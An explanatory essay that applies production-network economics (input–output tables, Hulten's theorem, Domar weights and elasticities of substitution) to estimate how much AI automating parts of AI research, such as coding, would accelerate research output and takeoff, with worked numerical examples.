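# What production network economics implies for automating AI research and the speed of takeoff

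## In what sense is AI research a production network?

A production network is a set of producers in which the output of some is an input of others. Coal is used to make electricity, electricity to make steel, and steel to make the machinery that mines coal. Economists study these networks to work out how a change in one producer's productivity affects the whole network.

AI research has become a production network, and it is unusual because its final product is now also one of its inputs. AI companies use their existing models to write code, run experiments and check results while developing the next model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that went into its codebase as of May 2026. If AI makes one such task ten times faster, the simplest economic estimate of the effect on overall AI progress multiplies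 the gain in that task by the task's share of spending. Forecasts of how quickly AI could far surpass human ability depend in part on whether that estimate holds when the product feeds back into its own production.

### A network of wheat and cloth

The economist Wassily Leontief made such networks measurable. In 1941 he calculated an input-output table for the American economy, work that earned him the 1973 Nobel Prize (Econlib, *Wassily Leontief*). His prize lecture, *Structure of the World Economy* (Leontief 1973), gives the example of the chemical industry, which uses coal directly as a raw material and indirectly in the form of electric power.

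*Input–Output Analysis*, an encyclopedia article, describes an economy small enough to check by hand. Each row in its table shows where a sector's yearly output goes, and each column shows what a sector uses.

| From / into | Agriculture | Manufacturing | Households | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture (bushels of wheat) | 25 | 20 | 55 | 100 |
| Manufacturing (yards of cloth) | 14 | 6 | 30 | 50 |
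| Households (years of labour) | 80 | 180 | 40 | 300 |

Making 50 yards of cloth takes 20 bushels of wheat, so one yard takes 0.40 bushels. Each yard also takes 0.12 yards of cloth, since manufacturing uses some of its own product. Economists call these figures input coefficients.

If households want one more yard of cloth, making it directly takes 0.40 bushels of wheat. Growing that wheat takes more wheat and some cloth, and the extra cloth takes more wheat again. The second round adds about 0.15 bushels, the third adds less, and the total converges to 0.66. If A is the table of coefficients for the two industries and y is what households want, total output is (I + A + A² + A³ + …)y, where I is the identity matrix and each power of A is one more round of suppliers. *Production Networks* (Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2019) calls the series in parentheses by its standard name, the Leontief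 inverse, and uses it to count every route by which one industry supplies another.

The sum is finite because each round is smaller than the last. An economy that needed more than a bushel of wheat to grow a bushel could not sustain itself.

Statistical agencies now publish far bigger tables. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis sums up its own as "Who sells what to whom" in *Input-Output Accounts* (2021) and says the most detailed version covers 402 industry groups. Theorists returned to the subject in force after Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues asked in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2012) whether trouble in one sector can shake a whole economy. They showed that when an economy is divided into many sectors, the sectors' random ups and downs largely cancel out unless some sectors matter much more than others as suppliers. AI research fits this description fairly well, because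 nearly everything in it depends on chips and, increasingly, on the models themselves.

### From chips to models and back

Chip designers and manufacturers supply computing power, or "compute", which AI companies buy or rent. The companies use some of it to run experiments, such as small training runs that test whether an idea works. They use some to run AI workers, which are copies of finished models that write code or analyse results (running a finished model is called "inference"). They also use compute for the long final training runs that produce the models they release.

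Experiments, together with researchers' judgement about which ones are worth running, lead to better algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure the quality of algorithms by the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving that compute doubles algorithmic efficiency. One simple yardstick is the compute needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 at predicting text, which fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The better algorithms are then combined with training compute and data to produce a more capable model.

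That model is then useful at several earlier stages. It can help with the software research that produced it, with designing more efficient chips, and with making them, which is why Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* counts separate feedback loops for software, chip technology and chip production. Better models also bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, but this feedback is slower.

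*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways a better model adds to the research workforce. Greater capability lets AI perform a larger share of research tasks. Greater efficiency gets more AI labour out of the same chips, which is like growing the population of automated researchers. A company could make its models much more efficient and still have to wait for people to do the tasks the models cannot.

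Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its ability to decide which goals to pursue. Human judgement is therefore still a separate input on the map, with its own arrow into experiments.

AI research differs from the production in Leontief's table because an algorithm, unlike the wheat a farmer sows, isn't used up, and every experiment in a company can use it at once. Input-output economists did extend their tables to stocks such as buildings and machinery, which an industry has to build up before it can expand. But the stock of ideas also changes how hard the next idea is to find. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes an innovation network, in which research in one sector raises the productivity of research in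 others. AI research is a production network in the ordinary sense as far as chips, electricity and labour are concerned, but applying the term to algorithms also requires a theory of growth.

### Where the prices stop

In Leontief's economy every delivery has a price. In AI research many of the most important deliveries never reach a market.

| Link | Where it lies | What price exists |
|---|---|---|
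| Chip makers and data centres to AI company | Between firms | Purchase price or rent |
| Researchers to experiments | People hired from outside, directed inside | Salaries |
| Data to training | Partly between firms | Contract price if bought, none if made in-house |
| Compute to experiments, AI workers or training | Inside the laboratory | None, only an internal budget |
| Experiments to algorithms to models | Inside the laboratory | None |
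| Models to the laboratory's own research | Inside the laboratory | None beyond the cost of the compute |
| Models to chip designers and other customers | Between firms | Subscription or usage fee |

Companies differ in what they make themselves and what they buy. Google, for instance, designs its own AI chips, so it does in-house part of what most of its rivals buy from other firms.

The method can be applied to a firm even without prices. According to *Input–Output Analysis*, economists have used it to study large integrated enterprises as well as nations. But it requires an input–output table, and outsiders can fill in very little of the one for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues collect the available data. One estimate puts final training runs at only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with experiments taking the rest. They found no data on the share of research spending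 that goes on running AI workers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding work by its models had grown a hundredfold in six months as a share of research compute, but the starting share is unknown.

### How easily one input replaces another

The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. In an example with invented numbers, if a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes models 0.5 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up the search for algorithms by 0.6 per cent, then the original improvement speeds up that search by 0.3 per cent.

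An elasticity describes a small change from where things stand today. For large changes a different number matters, the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input replaces another. John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced it independently in the early 1930s, as HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* notes. For two inputs X₁ and X₂ with marginal products M₁ and M₂ (the extra output from one more unit of each),

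σ = d ln(X₁/X₂) / d ln(M₂/M₁).

In a competitive market, the ratio of the inputs' marginal products equals the ratio of their prices. So if σ is 2 and the price of the second input rises by 1% relative to the first, producers increase the ratio of the first input to the second by about 2%.

The usual way to build this into a model is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow published in 1961. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, traces its history and finds it still in wide use. With two inputs it reads

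Y = [a·X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·X₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y is output and a, between zero and one, sets the weight of the first input. Everything interesting is in σ.

As σ falls to zero, the inputs become perfect complements, and output equals the scarcer of the two. For example, a thousand extra left shoes make no extra pairs without more right shoes.

When σ = 1, the function becomes Y = X₁^a · X₂^(1−a), the Cobb–Douglas function. Each input then keeps a constant share of spending whatever its price. For example, a driver might spend $40 on petrol every week whatever the price per litre.

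When σ is very large, the inputs are close substitutes, like two brands of bottled water. In the limit, their contributions add up, and a cheap, plentiful input can replace all the others.

Take a project with two tasks of equal weight (a = 0.5), both starting at one unit, and let AI multiply the output of the first task by 100 while the second stays as it was. The formula gives:

| σ | Total output, starting from 1 |
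|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 |

With σ at 0.5, the total could never reach 2, even if the first task became free and instant. Yet a one per cent improvement in that task raises the total by about half a per cent in every row except the top one, so someone who saw only small changes could hardly tell these projects apart. According to Growiec and Muck, whether σ is below or above one is crucial for long-run growth.

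Software work at Anthropic offers weak evidence that σ is below one. The company reports that human review of Claude's code became a new bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it. But it has since added an automated reviewer, and a task that AI takes over may stop being scarce. How hard it is to substitute one task for another is a separate question from how long people keep doing one of them, and this episode doesn't settle either question.

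### Two meanings of takeoff

"Takeoff" usually means the transition from AI that does part of AI research to AI far beyond human ability, and its speed is how long this takes. Economists often use the term for a sharp and lasting rise in the growth rate of economic output. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use this economic sense in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, where they model output growing faster and faster and ask how much automation would be enough to cause this.

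Either feedback loop could happen without the other. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities alone could accelerate algorithmic progress. AI might improve quickly at coding, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, while most of the economy changes little for a time. Conversely, useful models could raise output enough to pay for ever more chips, even if AI gives little help in finding new algorithms.

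Slow processes outside the laboratory would limit even a takeoff across all kinds of thinking. Anthropic writes, for example, that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use".

### Three ways the simple estimate can fail

The simple estimate from the start of this section can be made more exact. In the wheat economy, at $2 a bushel, farms sell $200 of wheat, including what they use themselves, and households consume $300 of goods and services as final output. Agriculture's Domar weight, D, is its sales divided by final output, or about 0.67. By Hulten's theorem, a 1 per cent rise in farm productivity raises final output by about 0.67 per cent, to a first order.

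Today's Domar weights can give a poor estimate when the change is large. If AI cuts the cost of one research task a hundredfold, the weights of all the tasks may shift. When the elasticity of substitution σ is below one, spending moves from the cheaper task towards whatever is still scarce, so the old weight overstates the gain, and when σ is above one, it understates the gain. The weights stay constant only in the Cobb–Douglas case, as in the baseline model of Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi.

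Domar weights also leave out feedback over time, a separate problem that would remain even if the weights never changed. The Domar weight of wheat includes the wheat used to grow wheat this year, but Domar weights don't capture how a gain in this year's research makes next year's research more productive. This omission may be minor for farming, but for AI research it could be most of the effect, depending on the returns to research, meaning how far technology advances for each doubling of cumulative research effort. For AI research, the omission tends to make the estimate too low, so it can offset or outweigh the curvature from bottlenecks.

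Distorted prices make the weights unreliable. A laboratory that minimizes its costs will spend until the last dollar on chips buys as much progress as the last dollar on salaries. Cunningham and colleagues show that if such a laboratory also has constant returns to scale, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. If the laboratory misjudges what its inputs are worth, the shares reflect its mistaken beliefs. If it cannot get all the chips it wants at the going price, its spending on them understates their value. A new algorithm that one team passes to another at no charge doesn't appear in the accounts.

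## What does the first-order rule predict when AI speeds up one research task?

In 1961 the economist Evsey Domar proposed a way to add up productivity gains across industries: multiply each industry's gain by its sales relative to final output. The weights looked odd, because they usually add up to more than one. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved that they are nevertheless the right weights for an economy in competitive equilibrium. If Y is final output, Aᵢ is the productivity of producer i and Dᵢ is its Domar weight, then

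d ln Y = D₁·d ln A₁ + D₂·d ln A₂ + … + Dₙ·d ln Aₙ,

with the supply of labour and other basic inputs held fixed. A small change in a natural logarithm is a percentage change.

### Why sales are the right weight

The wheat and cloth economy shows where the theorem comes from. Suppose farm productivity rises by 1 per cent, so that the same inputs yield 101 bushels instead of 100. The simplest use of the extra bushel is to give it to households. It is worth $2, which is 0.67 per cent of the economy's $300 final output, as farming's Domar weight predicts.

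Turning the bushel into cloth, or moving a few workers from farms to mills, would add almost nothing to the benefit, which is just the value of the bushel. In an efficient economy, the last bushel is already worth the same in every use, and so is the last hour of work. If either were worth more in another use, someone could have profited by moving it there before the improvement. This is an instance of the envelope theorem, which says that when a system is already at its optimum, a small outside change has the same first-order effect whether or not the system readjusts.

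Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi give the general derivation:

1. Imagine a planner who allocates every input so as to maximise W, an index of what households consume. For each good, consumption plus deliveries to other producers must equal output, yᵢ = Aᵢ·fᵢ(inputs).
2. Let ηᵢ be the value to the planner of one more unit of good i. By the envelope theorem we can hold all the planner's choices fixed, so a small rise in productivity is worth the extra output times its value: dW/dAᵢ = ηᵢ·yᵢ/Aᵢ.
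3. Multiplying both sides by Aᵢ/W turns this into percentages: d ln W/d ln Aᵢ = ηᵢ·yᵢ/W.
4. In a competitive economy the market reaches the planner's allocation, and prices are proportional to the planner's values. The right-hand side is then sales of good i divided by total final spending, which is Dᵢ.

Only the last step uses prices. Without competitive prices, the first three steps still describe what an ideal planner could gain, but nobody could calculate the weights from accounting data.

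### The network is already in the weights

Hulten's theorem accounts for the links between producers, though critics sometimes complain that first-order estimates ignore them. Households eat only 55 of the 100 bushels. Those 55 bushels are worth $110, so a weight based on final sales alone would be 0.37. Wheat used directly to produce the wheat and cloth that households consume adds 0.17, and wheat used in earlier rounds of production adds the remaining 0.13, which brings the total to 0.67 again. The totals match because a producer's sales already include every delivery that the Leontief inverse would count.

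According to the theorem, the shape of the network doesn't matter to a first order once the weights are known, and neither does how easily producers can replace one input with another. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) gives the example of Walmart and electricity production, each with sales of roughly 4 per cent of US GDP. A 1 per cent productivity gain in either one should raise output by about 0.04 per cent, even though almost every business runs on electricity and few depend on Walmart.

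It does change who benefits. Hulten distinguished the productivity gain that starts in a sector from the gain that finally reaches it, and compared this to the difference between who pays a tax and who bears it. How much of an improvement in farming shows up as more wheat and how much as more cloth depends on many substitution elasticities, and he thought these effects were generally too complicated to measure. But when he added them up across sectors, the unknown elasticities dropped out, leaving the Domar sum.

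At $5 a yard, manufacturers sell $250 of cloth, which gives manufacturing a weight of 0.83. Adding farming's 0.67 gives 1.5, so a 1 per cent gain in both industries raises final output by 1.5 per cent. Hulten explains that the rise is larger than 1 per cent because some of the extra output goes to other producers, who use it to produce more, and part of that goes to other producers in turn.

Syrquin (1987), in *Growth accounting with intermediate inputs and the transmission of technical change*, called this magnification more illusory than real, because it depends on how one measures a sector's productivity. In the wheat economy, farms buy $120 of wheat and cloth as inputs and add $80 of value. The extra $2 of wheat is a 1 per cent gain relative to the farms' total output but a 2.5 per cent gain relative to the value they add. Farms account for $80 of the economy's $300 of value added, a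 weight of 0.27, and 2.5 per cent times 0.27 is 0.67 per cent, the same answer as before. With productivity measured this way, the weights sum to one, so a sum above one isn't evidence that networks have a special power to multiply progress. The weight has to match the measure of productivity, which is easy to get wrong when someone reports that AI has made a task "ten times faster".

### A laboratory that codes ten times as productively

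Suppose a laboratory whose final output is research spends 30 per cent of its research budget on coding and the rest on tasks such as choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. AI then makes coding ten times as productive.

Coding has a Domar weight of 0.3. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.30, so the logarithm of research output rises by 0.3 × 2.30 = 0.69, and research output is multiplied by

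10^0.3 ≈ 2.0.

The first-order rule, in its logarithmic form, predicts that research output roughly doubles. The prediction is the same whether the code goes straight into a new model or into tools that speed up the laboratory's other work, because coding is 30 per cent of total spending in both cases.

The shares are invented, although 30 per cent is plausible for coding. In 2025, Anthropic asked its Claude models to estimate how programmers spend their time, and they put writing and maintaining code at 23 per cent and analysing and rewriting programs at another 15 per cent. Those are shares of programmers' hours, though, and a laboratory's costs also include a great deal of computing power.

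The tenfold gain has to apply to coding as a whole, measured as code produced per dollar of all inputs at the old prices. Suppose instead that it applies only to the programmers' labour, and that the 30 per cent is made up of 20 per cent for salaries and 10 per cent for computers. Baqaee and Farhi note that the right weight for a gain in a single input is the spending on that input. Here that weight is 0.2, so the predicted gain in research falls from 2.0 to about 1.6.

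For a 10 per cent gain in coding productivity, the rule predicts that research output rises by about 3 per cent, whether one works with logarithms, percentage gains in productivity or percentage savings in cost. For a tenfold gain, the prediction depends on which of the three one uses.

| How the tenfold gain enters the rule | Calculation | Research output, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| As a 90% saving in the cost of coding | 1 / (1 − 0.3 × 0.9) | 1.4 |
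| As a change in logarithms | 10^0.3 | 2.0 |
| As a 900% rise in productivity | 1 + 0.3 × 9 | 3.7 |

All three are valid first-order approximations, but the spread between them indicates that the change is too large for a first-order approximation to determine the answer. Economists usually prefer the logarithmic version because it is exact in the Cobb–Douglas case, where spending shares stay constant.

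### Acemoglu's forecast for the whole economy

The best-known application of the rule to AI concerns the American economy rather than a laboratory. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined. He first circulated the paper in April 2024. His method was to multiply the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving in those tasks, and the first draft's calculation had four factors:

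| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, weighted by their economic importance | 19.9% | Ratings of what language models could help with |
| Exposed tasks that firms could profitably automate within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | Average of experiments on writing and customer support |
| Labour's share of the cost of the tasks | 57% | Industry data |
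| Rise in TFP over ten years | 0.71% | Product of the four |

Later versions of the paper lowered the figure slightly, to 0.66 per cent. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. When he allowed for harder tasks, the first draft's estimate fell below 0.55 per cent. His forecast for GDP was larger, since firms would also invest more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives it as between 1.1 and 1.6 per cent over the decade.

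This forecast is from early 2024 and relies on earlier experiments with chatbots that could draft a memo or suggest a reply to a customer. Those experiments took place well before AI systems could carry out long pieces of work on their own.

Many readers found the result implausibly small. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, noted that 0.71 per cent over ten years is about 0.07 per cent a year, and suggested that 0.71 percentage points a year would have been plausible. Others applied the same rule with different inputs.

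Anthropic did so in November 2025, when it had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 real conversations would have taken without AI. The average time saving was 80 per cent, compared with Acemoglu's 27 per cent saving in labour costs. Applied across the economy over ten years, this implied an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, or about 1.1 percentage points of TFP growth, roughly fifteen times Acemoglu's figure. The estimate assumed that everyone would adopt AI and that AI would stop improving, and it left out the time people spent checking Claude's work after the conversation ended. Anthropic later accounted for failed tasks, which roughly halved the estimate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half after analyzing Claude's real-world failure*.

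*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) found in experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers that each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task took by 8 per cent. Projecting this forward gave an average productivity gain of 175 per cent per task. Multiplying that by 19.9 per cent of tasks and a labour share of 57 per cent gives a total gain of about 20 per cent over ten years, 28 times Acemoglu's original result. Part of the gap arises because the paper left out which tasks are profitable to automate. Another part comes from the choice of units, which also mattered in the laboratory. A 175 per cent rise in productivity is equivalent to a 64 per cent cost saving, and putting the cost saving into the formula, as Acemoglu did, would have given 7 per cent instead of 20.

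So forecasts that all use Hulten's theorem can differ by more than a factor of ten. They add up gains in the same way, and nearly all of the difference comes from which gains they include. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) adds that such estimates depend heavily on how gains taper off from one task or firm to the next, which researchers have rarely measured directly.

A different objection is that the calculation leaves out the ways AI might matter most. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* starts from Acemoglu's own list of four channels: AI can take over tasks from people, make people better at the tasks they keep, make machines better at the tasks they already do, and create new tasks. The headline estimate covers only the first two. Acemoglu also left out AI's effects on scientific discovery because large advances of that kind seemed unlikely within ten years.

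Acemoglu's defence is that nobody has shown where the missing gains would come from. Asked about new tasks for people working with generative AI, he told MIT, "I don't think we know those yet". Some evidence on existing tasks supports him. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* cites Danish administrative data that show only small effects of chatbots on workers' earnings and hours, although experiments had found large gains in particular tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) likewise traces Acemoglu's modest result to the limited share of tasks that firms can profitably automate and the difficulty of extending AI to complex work that depends on context.

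That defence is fairly strong for the economy of 2024 but much weaker for AI research. An AI lab doesn't have to wait for other firms to adopt its AI, and much of its work is coding, where AI is already useful. Whether or not it is reasonable to leave scientific discovery out of a ten-year GDP forecast, doing so removes the effect that matters when research produces AI that is better at research.

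### The conditions AI research breaks

Hulten's theorem applies only to changes small enough to leave the weights unchanged. A tenfold gain in coding is not small, nor is an 80 per cent cut in task time, so second-order terms, which correct for changes in the weights, may matter a lot.

The rule also requires efficient prices. Hulten assumed competitive markets and constant returns to scale, so each input earns what it adds to output. If a laboratory is short of chips, its spending understates what compute is worth, and coding's 30 per cent share of the budget overstates coding's true weight. In principle, the laboratory could correct for this by estimating what each input is worth.

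The first-order rule assumes that productivity is determined outside the model, a condition that AI research breaks by its very nature. Hulten took the level of technology and the supply of basic inputs as given, and asked how output responds when technology changes. He knew that this left out an effect present even in an ordinary economy. Higher productivity raises output, some of the extra output becomes new machines, and those machines raise output again. In an earlier paper, he had included this effect for the United States between 1948 and 1966. Counted the usual way, productivity grew by 1.42 per cent a year and explained 34 per cent of economic growth. Including the extra machines raised these figures to 2.67 per cent and 64 per cent.

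Accumulation alone doesn't rule out using the theorem. Baqaee and Farhi point out that their model can treat the same good in different years as separate products, such as wheat this year and wheat next year. But applying this to AI research would require a price for this month's algorithm as an input into every later month's work. And since algorithms aren't used up, doubling all of a laboratory's inputs, including its stock of algorithms, could more than double its research, which would conflict with constant returns.

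With AI research, the feedback also runs through technology itself. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) write that automating research allows machines to "self-improve", whereas automating production allows them to self-replicate. They find that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not bring one about alone, so a broken condition doesn't imply runaway growth.

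The laboratory's doubling is best read as applying to a single period. With today's algorithms and chips, the same budget yields twice as much research. If that research produces a better coding model, the tenfold gain may be twentyfold a year later, and coding may take a different share of the budget. The rule can then be applied again with the new numbers, but it cannot predict them.

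## How wrong is the first-order rule when the speed-up is large?

A tenfold speed-up in coding can be treated as a series of small ones. Hulten's theorem gives the right answer for each small step if we use coding's weight at that step. If that weight stayed at 0.3 throughout, research output would double. If it shrinks as coding gets faster, each step adds less than the one before, and output less than doubles. Baqaee and Farhi worked out how the weights change, and therefore how large the first-order rule's error is.

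### How the weights move

By Hulten's theorem, the slope of ln Y with respect to ln Aᵢ is the current Domar weight Dᵢ, so the second-order term is simply the change in that weight. Baqaee and Farhi split it into two parts:

d² ln Y / d(ln Aᵢ)² = dDᵢ / d ln Aᵢ = (Dᵢ/ξ) · Σ Dⱼ·(1 − 1/ρⱼᵢ) + Dᵢ · (d ln ξ / d ln Aᵢ),

where the sum runs over every producer j other than i.

The first part describes substitution. When producer i becomes 1 per cent more productive, its weight relative to producer j's changes by (1 − 1/ρⱼᵢ) per cent. If ρ is between zero and one, producer i's relative weight falls. The sum combines these changes across all the other producers, counting larger ones more. ρ is a kind of elasticity of substitution, but it differs from σ because it also reflects how easily workers and other inputs can move between producers.

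The second part describes how much producers buy from one another. The Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for the sum of all the Domar weights, which was 1.5 in the wheat and cloth economy. Suppose a factory makes two machines a year, wears out one of them in production and sells the other. Its sales, counting the machine it uses itself, are twice final output, so ξ is 2. If the factory becomes twice as productive and needs machines and workers in fixed proportions, it makes four machines, still wears out one, and sells three. The first-order rule predicts 2² = 4. The rule therefore overestimates the gain even in about the simplest case of a product used in its own production, if nothing carries over to the next year.

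In a laboratory whose tasks don't buy from one another, ξ stays at 1 and the second part disappears. Baqaee and Farhi's formula then reduces to

dD / d ln A = D · (1 − D) · (σ − 1) / (σ·(1 − m) + m),

where σ is the ordinary elasticity of substitution between tasks, and m is the weight, from zero to one, of those inputs to each task that can move to other tasks.

The factor D·(1 − D) is largest when a task takes half of all spending. It is small for a tiny task, which has little effect on the total, and for a task that takes nearly all spending, because little else can limit the gains. Coding's share is 30 per cent, so the factor is 0.21, close to its maximum of 0.25. The sign of the correction depends on (σ − 1), which is negative for complements, positive for substitutes and zero in the Cobb–Douglas case.

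The denominator equals 1 if all inputs can move and σ if none can, so with σ at 0.5, the correction is twice as large when no inputs can move. Returns to scale also affect the correction through the denominator, because Baqaee and Farhi model a producer with diminishing returns as one with a fixed input, such as a site or a specialist team, that it cannot expand along with the others.

### The tenfold speed-up, worked out exactly

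For a laboratory this simple there is no need to approximate. Suppose that σ is 0.5, which makes the tasks moderate complements (researchers disagree about the true value in AI research). Coding starts with 30 per cent of spending and becomes ten times as productive. If every task keeps the people and computers it had, research output becomes

1 / (0.3/10 + 0.7) = 1.37 times what it was.

If the laboratory can move its inputs freely between tasks, the figure is

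1 / (0.3/√10 + 0.7)² = 1.58.

The first-order rule predicted a factor of 2.0, or a gain of 100 per cent. It gets the direction and rough order of magnitude right, but the true gain is 37 or 58 per cent.

Moving inputs helps because coding no longer needs as many of them. If inputs can move freely, coding's share of the total drops from 30 to 12 per cent. The laboratory still gets about four times as much code as before, and every other task has 26 per cent more people and computers. If half of each task's inputs by weight can move (m = 0.5), research rises by a factor of 1.50.

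Total output grows faster when workers leave the task that has improved most. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) studies the same issue for whole industries and explains why in an appendix. Keeping everyone in the fast-improving sector would produce more of its good, but buyers would take the extra only at a much lower price. Workers add more value elsewhere, so moving them spreads the gain to sectors that haven't improved.

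Which case fits a real laboratory depends on the input and how long the laboratory has to reallocate it. A company can switch chips from running AI coders to running experiments fairly quickly, but it cannot so easily turn a programmer into someone with good judgement about which experiments to run.

Even if coding became free and instant, research output would rise to at most 1.43 times its original level with inputs fixed, or 2.04 times if everyone who used to write code could do something else. The first-order prediction for a tenfold speed-up is therefore nearly as high as the larger of these limits.

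These results depend heavily on σ, as the same calculation for other values shows.

| σ | Tenfold gain, inputs fixed | Tenfold gain, inputs mobile | Ceiling, inputs fixed | Ceiling, inputs mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.09 | 1.44 | 1.09 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.58 | 1.43 | 2.04 |
| 0.9 | 1.88 | 1.89 | 25 | 35 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | None | None |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.7 | None | None |

With σ at 2, the rule instead understates the gain, and research rises 2.7 times even if no inputs move. Baqaee and Farhi note that industries tend to be complements, while firms within an industry tend to be substitutes. Something similar may hold inside a laboratory, where two coding tools can replace each other but neither can easily replace a decision about what to test.

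The table also shows why the first-order rule gave three answers for the tenfold gain in different units. Each is exact for some laboratory. The 1.4 from cost savings is exact if σ is 0.5 and inputs are fixed, the 2.0 from logarithms if σ is 1, and the 3.7 from percentage gains if σ is 2 and inputs move freely. Choosing the units for a change this large therefore amounts to choosing a value of σ. When inputs are complements, the logarithmic version gives too high an answer. The cost-saving version, which is closer to what Acemoglu used, gives too low an answer when σ is 0.5 and inputs can move.

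### Correcting the rule can overcorrect it

The second-order approximation adds half the change in the weight, multiplied by the square of the logarithmic gain:

ln Y ≈ D·ln A + ½ · (dD/d ln A) · (ln A)².

For the laboratory with σ at 0.5 and fixed inputs, this gives 0.69 − 0.56 = 0.13, so research rises by a factor of 1.14. With mobile inputs it rises by a factor of 1.51. Both figures are lower than the exact ones, and the error in the first is about what one would expect from using the method well outside its range.

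| Gain in coding | First-order | Second-order, fixed | Exact, fixed | Second-order, mobile | Exact, mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 1.14 | 1.37 | 1.51 | 1.58 |
| 100 times | 4.0 | 0.43 | 1.42 | 1.31 | 1.88 |

The correction works very well for a doubling, but for a hundredfold gain with fixed inputs it absurdly predicts that better coding would cut research by more than half. It assumes that coding's weight keeps falling at its initial rate, which would bring the weight to zero after roughly a fourfold gain. The true weight falls more and more slowly and is still 0.04 after a tenfold gain.

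If a speed-up has already happened and the weights before and after are both known, a better method is to average the weights and multiply by the change in productivity. With fixed inputs, coding's weight falls from 0.30 to 0.04, so the average is 0.17 and the estimate is 1.48. With mobile inputs, the estimate is 1.62. This method still overshoots a little, but it doesn't require knowing σ. It cannot be used to forecast a speed-up because it requires data from afterwards.

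Baqaee and Farhi applied this method to the oil shocks of the 1970s. The price of crude oil rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to $11 in 1974 and $31 in 1979, and spending on crude rose from 1.8 to 7.6 per cent of world GDP. They measured the shock by how far cumulative growth in crude output had fallen short of its trend by 1980, which was 13 per cent. Multiplying this by the 1972 spending share of 1.8 per cent gives a loss of 0.23 per cent of world output. Using the average share of 4.7 per cent gives a loss of 0.61 per cent, 2.6 times as much.

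The 13 per cent is debatable, as they admit, but the factor of 2.6 depends only on oil's share of spending before and after. The calculation assumes that the shortage drove the share up, which seems reasonable because the share was back to its old level by 1986.

### Why losses spread and gains stop

The correction made the loss from the oil shock bigger and the gain in the laboratory smaller, both because of complementarity. When something essential becomes scarce, buyers can't do without it, so they spend more and more on it and its weight rises as the loss grows. When it becomes plentiful, they soon have enough, so its weight falls as the gain grows.

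Suppose that coding productivity fell tenfold, perhaps because the laboratory's programmers had come to rely on AI tools and then lost access to them. The first-order rule predicts that research would fall by half. With σ at 0.5, it would fall by 73 per cent if inputs are fixed and by 63 per cent if they can move. By comparison, a tenfold rise in coding productivity with inputs fixed would increase research by only 37 per cent.

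The strength of this asymmetry depends on a producer's place in the network as well as its size. Baqaee and Farhi compare US oil and gas with retail trade, which has a similar sales share. In their model, a large fall in productivity does much more damage in oil and gas than in retail. Nearly every industry uses energy, so households can't avoid the problem by buying different things. Oil and gas also uses few inputs from other industries, so the economy can't do much to raise its production by supplying more of them. Computing power has a similar role in a laboratory, because almost every task needs some.

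They also estimated how much this curvature lowers average output in ordinary times. They built a model from data on 88 US sectors, excluding government, and gave each sector random productivity shocks as variable as those it had experienced between 1960 and 2005. The elasticities came from earlier studies: 0.9 between the goods that households buy, 0.5 between an industry's own labour and the inputs it buys, and almost zero between those inputs. They then drew 50,000 sets of shocks and compared average output with that of a nearly Cobb–Douglas economy.

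Good and bad shocks didn't cancel out. When workers couldn't change industry, shocks of the size seen over one year lowered average output by 0.23 per cent, and shocks of the size seen over four years lowered it by 1.3 per cent. When workers could move, the losses were about 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. The usual estimate of the harm from business cycles, which counts only people's dislike of risk, was much smaller in the same model, at 0.01 and 0.05 per cent.

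The version with immobile workers also matched how much actual Domar weights fluctuate, while in the version with mobile workers they fluctuated too little. This is some evidence that inputs move slowly in practice, but the test assumes that only productivity changes the weights, and shifts in taste can change them too.

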